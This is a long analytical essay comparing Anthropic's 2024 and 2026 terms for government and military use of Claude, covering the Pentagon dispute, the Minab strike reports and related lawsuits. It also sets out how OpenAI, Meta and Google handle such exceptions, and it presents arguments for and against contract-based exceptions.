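Suppose an agency wants Claude to pose as an invented buyer and write to a foreign arms dealer to learn what the dealer has for sale. In 2024 the agency would have had to ask Anthropic for a new exception, because the general policy forbids invented personas that mislead people and the existing exception for analysis would not have covered the letters. Under a contract that excluded only mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, the agency would have needed only its own lawyers' approval. If Anthropic objected, it would have had to persuade the agency to accept a new restriction.

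The qualifiers in the 2024 permission, "legally authorized" and "foreign", limit what an agency may do, while those in the 2026 exclusions, "mass" and "fully", limit what Anthropic forbids. For example, if Claude picks a target and an officer approves it, the weapon is not fully autonomous, so the exclusion does not cover it.

The terms in force in January 2026 seem to have been somewhere between the two models. The broader version may still have applied for a while, since Amodei promised that if the Pentagon replaced Claude, the models would remain available during the changeover "on the expansive terms we have proposed". It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon accepted those terms for its last months with Claude.

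The table below compares the terms Anthropic announced in June 2024 with the evidence on the Pentagon's terms and use in early 2026. "Unsettled" means the public record does not show what the later contracts allowed.

| Activity | June 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing foreign intelligence | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed and in use |
| Recommending what to do about it | Not clearly covered | Planned in October 2025; adoption unsettled |
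| Collecting intelligence | Outside the exception | Some kinds allowed; which ones is unsettled |
| Offensive cyber operations | Banned | Allowed; any requirement for human approval is unsettled |
| War games and training material | Training scenarios encouraged; war games not mentioned | Modeling and simulation in use |
| Planning military operations | Outside the exception; banned where it involved using weapons | In use; limits unsettled |
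| Finding targets for strikes that a person approves | Banned as part of using weapons | Reportedly in use; contract wording unsettled |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Banned by the general rules on weapons and violence | Banned |
| Designing other weapons | Banned | Unsettled |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Banned |
| Surveillance of a few people at home | Banned | Unsettled |
| Disinformation and censorship | Banned | No evidence of a change, but unsettled |
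| Test environments for future uses | Not mentioned | Planned in October 2025; adoption unsettled |
| Using models above ASL-2 under the exceptions | Not allowed | Unsettled; Anthropic never publicly withdrew the limit |

### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement. During the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International attributed the strike to the United States, called it unlawful, and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation.

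The military was using Claude in the war to help process intelligence and targeting data, according to reports that Fortune (2026) summarized in March. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site relaying a BBC report, said Claude was part of the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped identify potential targets. One of these systems was Maven, which Palantir supplies. Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026).

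None of this shows that Claude handled any information about the school. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings by late November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model contributed to the error, repeated one already in a database, or had no part in the strike.

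In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a role in the strike. That is believable, since the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. This follows from the February statement, because he said a human makes the final decision, and a weapon whose target a human has approved is not fully autonomous.

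Under the 2024 wording, the answer would have depended on what Claude did. An analyst's request to translate a report about the buildings on the site would have counted as foreign intelligence analysis. An officer's request to put the site on a ranked list of places to bomb would have fallen under the ban on the use of weapons, even if people checked the list afterwards. The February exclusions permit both requests as long as a person approves the strike.

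Amodei did not say how much a person has to do for the decision to count as human. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't show how long an officer spent on each target, because many officers work at once and militaries prepare target lists long before a war. But an officer who had only a minute to review a strike would still be in the loop under the February definition, which excludes only weapons that remove people "entirely". In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military also stressed that humans make the final decisions.

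A similar question came up over the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service contrasted reports that the military had used Claude in the operation with Anthropic's ban on inciting violence and designing weapons. But that ban is in the general policy, and the Pentagon's partners had accepted looser terms by then. The public policy had therefore become a misleading guide to military use, and the contrast does not show that the Pentagon broke its contract.

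### The break with the Pentagon

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in all contracts for AI services. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, but the company refused to give up its two exclusions.

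On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and signed the formal decision on 3 March. The Pentagon canceled its $200 million agreement. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended the deal that had made Claude available to all three branches. The State and Treasury Departments were among the agencies that stopped using it.

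Even so, the talks continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic received notice of the formal designation that evening.

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was invalid. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

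The appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explained that the September ruling concerned a different legal basis and did not overturn the August one. The September ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

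On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

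The Pentagon took longer than six months to replace Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to a Pentagon statement that Fortune (2026) reported. In September officials said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved and that they aimed to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude until then, including in operations against Iran.

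### Who still uses Claude

There is no public list of the federal agencies using Claude in December 2026. Judge Lin found the President's order to all agencies unlawful, which removed an obstacle for civilian ones, but the ruling did not require any of them to resume using Claude.

The most recent evidence about particular agencies is from April 2026 and concerns Mythos. The court cited news reports that named the NSA and NASA. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The White House budget office was also preparing rules that would let agencies use the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it should have stopped by October with the rest of the department, unless it received an exemption that neither side has disclosed.

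Livermore's position is also unclear. In March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, ordered its teams to pause agency-funded work that relied on Claude. Anthropic has since announced on its website that it will spend $150 million over three years on the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. This suggests that relations with the civilian side of the government have improved, but Anthropic did not say in the notice which agencies will use Claude.

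The terms, like the list of users, are unclear. A civilian agency without tailored terms would have to follow the general Usage Policy. Anthropic gave national security agencies free help with Mythos for securing critical software, but has not published the conditions. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, could still have an exception for foreign intelligence analysis, since the tailoring clause remains in the policy. Neither Anthropic nor the CIA has confirmed such a contract.

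## Arguments for and against exceptions made by contract

Anthropic never published a full defense of the government exceptions. In its June 2024 announcement Anthropic called them "carefully calibrated to enable beneficial uses" and gave three examples. Together with the company's later statements, this suggests an argument along the following lines:

1. Governments have lawful duties, such as national defense, that private users lack.
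2. Some of the work those duties require prevents serious harm.
3. Legal oversight and the limits in the contract keep the risk of misuse acceptably low.
4. Therefore, a ban that treats every customer alike costs more than it saves.

### Lawful duties

Government agencies do have duties under law, but this does little to justify an exception without some way of choosing between governments. China's intelligence agencies also have duties under Chinese law, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to write an exception for them. According to Amodei, the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic answers that it selects its customers and wants to help democracies defend themselves. This position is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic's judgment of which governments deserve trust.

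The FBI and the Secret Service are a harder case, because they belong to the same government and have lawful duties too. In 2025 Anthropic refused to make an exception for surveillance by federal law enforcement. Gizmodo reported that an administration official complained the company was making a moral judgment about how these agencies work, and the official was right. The refusal also fits badly with the third premise, because American law protects an American suspect much better than a foreigner abroad. If legal oversight made an exception safe, domestic policing would have been a safer first exception than foreign intelligence.

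The best reply is that a government can use domestic surveillance against opponents, journalists and voters, and so weaken the elections and courts that are supposed to restrain it. Studying a foreign army carries less of that risk. Anthropic did not give this reason in 2024, but it would explain why the company lifted its restrictions for foreign intelligence work and not for domestic surveillance.

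### Preventing harm

Few people would deny that finding traffickers or warning of an invasion prevents harm, but it is less clear how much of this benefit depends on Claude. Intelligence agencies did this work long before language models existed, and an agency that Anthropic turned away could buy a model from one of its competitors.

There is good evidence that officials found Claude useful. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, reported that Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting where he threatened the company. But this praise does not show that Claude's analysis ever led to a rescue or a timely warning. Anthropic promised in 2024 to evaluate its government partnerships and their impacts regularly, but it does not seem to have published any evaluation.

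A defender can answer that the existence of other suppliers weakens both sides of the argument. If an agency would have done the same analysis with another model, Anthropic's refusal would have prevented little misuse. The differences between suppliers then matter, and a supplier that cares about limits can at least write them into its contract. But a company could use this reply to justify almost any sale by claiming that someone else would have sold with fewer conditions. The reply needs a limit on which sales it can justify, and in 2024 the bans that Anthropic kept in place provided one.

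### Two layers of protection

The 2024 terms required agencies' use to be "legally authorized", a duty they already had. The terms also kept bans that applied even to lawful conduct.

A contract adds protection only if it stops improper uses that the government's own checks miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government lawyers and inspectors stop nine out of ten improper uses, and that a contract would also stop nine out of ten. If the two checks are independent, one improper use in a hundred gets past both. But if the contract only repeats the law, and the same government lawyers interpret both, the contract stops nothing that they missed, and one improper use in ten gets through. Most of the contract's added protection therefore has to come from the bans it keeps.

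Critics can fairly object that Anthropic cannot check whether the Pentagon is observing those bans when it works on classified networks. But a ban can have some effect even if the supplier can't enforce it, because agency lawyers read contracts and an official who sees a ban in writing has a reason to refuse a request. The Pentagon's determination to remove two restrictions in 2026 suggests that it expected to be bound by them, although it may have objected purely on principle.

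### Public exceptions as an alternative

Even if all three premises hold, they support making exceptions but not necessarily making them in private. Anthropic could have added a public exception to the Usage Policy, as it did for back-office police work. It could have stated which clauses it was lifting, for what kind of work and on what conditions, while still choosing which agencies qualified.

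Defenders of private terms might say that a detailed exception would reveal an agency's methods, or that a rule open to everyone would invite claims from governments that Anthropic does not trust. The first point justifies keeping some details secret, but hardly the fact that a contract permits offensive cyber operations, since the American government openly acknowledges having units that carry them out. Anthropic could resolve the second by stating in the public text that it must approve each agency.

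### Secrecy and the tendency to widen

ConductAtlas objects to private exceptions because the published bans may not apply to a government customer, and there is no mechanism for telling the public what Anthropic has allowed. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a similar concern about military AI in general, warning in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* that "layers of opacity" would make its effects in war very hard to understand.

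Intelligence contracts are normally secret. Congressional committees can examine what the agencies do, but they have no duty to enforce a supplier's bans. Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's terms came out because the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute that went to court. If they had reached agreement in early 2026, outsiders might still believe that Anthropic banned all offensive cyber operations.

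Critics also expect private exceptions to grow, and so far they have. The pressure comes mainly from agencies asking for broader exceptions, because the people they study do not know the contracts exist and cannot ask for narrower ones. The source who described Anthropic's plans to Axios in 2025 gave a more favorable explanation, saying that better models had made some national security uses safe enough to allow. Both explanations are probably partly true. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 shows that the growth had a limit, although by then the company had offered to drop most of its other restrictions.

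### How much "legally authorized" excludes

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two groups that campaign for privacy, supported Anthropic in the Washington appeal. In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that permission for "all lawful uses" would do little to protect Americans. Much of their reasoning also applies to the 2024 requirement of legal authority.

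One weakness is that the law does not cover some important kinds of data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to obtain a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain records from communications companies, but it does not cover purchases from data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Military customers have also bought location data that a broker gathered from a weather app and from popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

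The executive branch can also interpret a law broadly in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. ACLU and CDT recalled that officials took this to cover records of virtually every phone call in the United States, because a small fraction might prove useful later. Government lawyers also secretly approved the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping after the September 2001 attacks. An agency running either program could have told a supplier that its analysis was legally authorized.

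People who suspect that an agency is watching them have trouble getting a court to decide their case. They usually cannot prove that the surveillance happened, and even if they find enough public evidence to proceed, the government can ask the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

AI makes these gaps more serious even if the law stays the same. The Astral Codex Ten guest post points out that the cost of staff used to be a strong protection, since no agency could hire enough people to read a whole country's messages. A language model could read them and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Legal authority to analyze a database therefore permits much more intrusive work than it did when officials first obtained it.

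One reply is that lawmakers sometimes correct the law. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, but only after years of collection and a leak by Edward Snowden. The other is that Anthropic did not rely on legality alone in 2024, because it kept its ban on domestic surveillance. The ban is a good answer for purchases of Americans' data, but only a partial one for Americans who correspond with foreigners, and it does not help the foreigners. Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA covers nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. In a footnote, the ACLU and CDT cited a New York Times report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its models on information collected under FISA, and said this raised important questions about where the company drew the line.

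### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon also objected to the restrictions. Its January 2026 AI strategy told officials to seek models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by longform.social. Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "operational veto". When Judge Lin ruled for the company in March, Michael wrote that the ruling was an attempt to upend the President's role as commander in chief, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*.

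The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the American people. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

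The claim about accountability is strong because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that decides which intelligence work a leading model may do has some influence over foreign policy. Anthropic replies that it decides only what to sell. In its brief, it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and listed ordinary ways to stop using one, such as ending a contract for the government's convenience. Judge Lin made a similar point in March, observing that the Pentagon could stop using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command.

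Anthropic proposed a disclaimer that would have denied it any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to a sworn account quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic vs DoW 6*. The disclaimer would not have satisfied officials who objected to the restrictions themselves, but it makes the accusation that Anthropic sought a veto hard to defend.

The appeal to elected government also has a gap, because Congress is elected too. Agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant mainly because a 1986 statute does not mention data brokers, not because Congress debated and approved the practice. When executive lawyers conclude in secret that a new use of AI is lawful, voters have had very little say. Accountability is therefore a better reason for Congress to set the limits than for the Pentagon's lawyers to set them.

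The claim about operational risk is harder to answer. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, so a commander in the middle of a war could not quickly switch to another model. If the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what a clause meant, officers might hold back from a lawful use they needed. Clear terms and a second supplier would reduce this risk without removing every restriction, but a second supplier would not help if it insisted on the same limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said that several other leading labs generally shared its "red lines". If all of them enforced such limits, the Pentagon would have no alternative, and a few companies would in effect be making public policy.

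The courts have not settled who should decide which uses to allow. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Washington appeals court was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The court was considering the government's power to exclude a supplier, and it did not establish that a supplier must accept any lawful use.

### Anthropic's reasons for its two exclusions

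In February 2026 Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each use that Anthropic still refused to allow. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. For example, he wrote, current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

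A single record of this kind reveals little, perhaps only that a phone spent an hour near a church on a Tuesday evening. Combined with a year of the phone's other movements, the phones regularly near it and the websites its owner visited, it could reveal the owner's religion, friends, illnesses and politics. Amodei argued that AI can assemble such a picture of anyone, automatically and on a huge scale. He added that the intelligence agencies themselves had acknowledged the privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

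This does not strictly contradict the 2024 exceptions, though it seems to conflict with them. Anthropic was willing to rely on an agency's legal authority in those exceptions, but legality was never the only condition.

Anthropic's 2026 reason for excluding domestic surveillance also applies to surveillance of foreigners. Brokers sell foreigners' location records too, and AI can combine them just as easily. If outdated law is the problem, it is a worse problem for people abroad, whom American law hardly protects. To exclude only domestic surveillance, Anthropic also has to claim that a government's surveillance of its own people does special damage to democracy. That claim is reasonable, but it is a reason to protect self-government more than privacy, and it doesn't help foreigners whose records end up in an analyst's files.

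Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but his main objection was that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. Someone who trusts legal authority can easily accept this argument, since a lawful weapon can still hit the wrong people. The Pentagon could answer that it tests models itself and can judge the risk. Anthropic does not have to accept that judgment, just as a manufacturer does not have to supply a part for a machine it considers unsafe.

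The reliability argument will lose force as models improve, but Astral Codex Ten gave another that would still apply. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as to fire on protesters, and the fear of refusal restrains leaders who might give such orders. A fully robotic force would remove that restraint even if it never made a mistake. Amodei came close to this argument when he wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops, but he framed the problem as missing oversight and guardrails, which someone could eventually supply.

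### How OpenAI changed its terms

OpenAI accommodated government work by changing its public usage policy. Until January 2024, the policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Every customer could read and rely on this change, unlike a private exception. However, OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred national security and intelligence uses without its review and approval, which again left much of the decision to private discussions.

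OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on classified use in February 2026, just after the government broke with Anthropic, and published several of the clauses. The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", with limits. The Pentagon may not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. As originally published, the agreement also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities.

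These limits drew immediate criticism. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of CDT said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a version date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, but not for the other laws and policies. The expert consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

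On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including surveillance through purchased personal data. This covers Amodei's example. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, publicly acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", as TechRadar reported. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled messages had raised further questions about what it would do for the government. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for dispute, because agencies have often described their collection of Americans' messages as incidental.

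OpenAI has a stronger case on enforcement because it runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and assigns security-cleared staff to the work. It criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, which fairly describes Anthropic's position on classified networks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would tolerate a filter that blocked a lawful use. Keeping the model in the cloud also does not rule out autonomous weapons, since a model could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does.

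### Meta and Google

Meta's policy for its Llama models is similar to Anthropic's, with a public ban that the company lifts for chosen customers. Meta publishes the models' weights, the files needed to run them, and its acceptable use policy banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that American defense and national security agencies could use Llama anyway, as could contractors it named, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It kept the ban in the public policy for Llama 4 in April 2025, and later that year it extended the permission to more American allies.

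The important difference is that an agency with its own copy of Llama does not depend on Meta to keep it running. This largely answers the Pentagon's worry that a supplier could withdraw a critical technology. It also means Meta can do little to enforce its restrictions. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama despite the ban.

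In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. In the current principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its separate rules for users of its generative AI allow it to make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Readers cannot tell from either text what the Pentagon may do with Gemini, Google's main model, which was the first on GenAI.mil.

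| Company | What the public can see | Who can change the limits | If supplier and agency disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The general policy, brief descriptions of the exceptions, and details from lawsuits | Anthropic for the general policy; both sides for a contract | Anthropic can stop supplying models but cannot shut down one on a classified network |
| OpenAI | The general policy and selected clauses of the Pentagon agreement | OpenAI for the general policy; both sides for the contract; possibly the Pentagon, where a clause follows its policies | OpenAI can terminate for a violation, and its filters may block the use |
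| Meta | The public ban, the announcement and the names of partner companies | Meta, for new models and permissions | Meta can end a license but has no technical control over copies |
| Google | General principles and rules for users | Google for both; contract terms not published | Not public |

OpenAI does best on openness, because readers can examine the actual clauses, and their criticism led to a change within days. It may also do best on enforcement, if its cloud controls work as described. But Anthropic's 2024 terms were stricter in one important respect, because they allowed one kind of lawful work and left the rest under the general policy, whereas OpenAI's agreement starts by allowing every lawful purpose. Google's revision is the hardest to judge, since it removed a public promise without showing what limits, if any, replaced it for government customers.

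None of the companies has published a procedure for an independent body to decide whether a disputed use is allowed. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen. Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop the Pentagon from retaliating against OpenAI, as it had against Anthropic, if they disagreed. OpenAI's published clauses do not address this.
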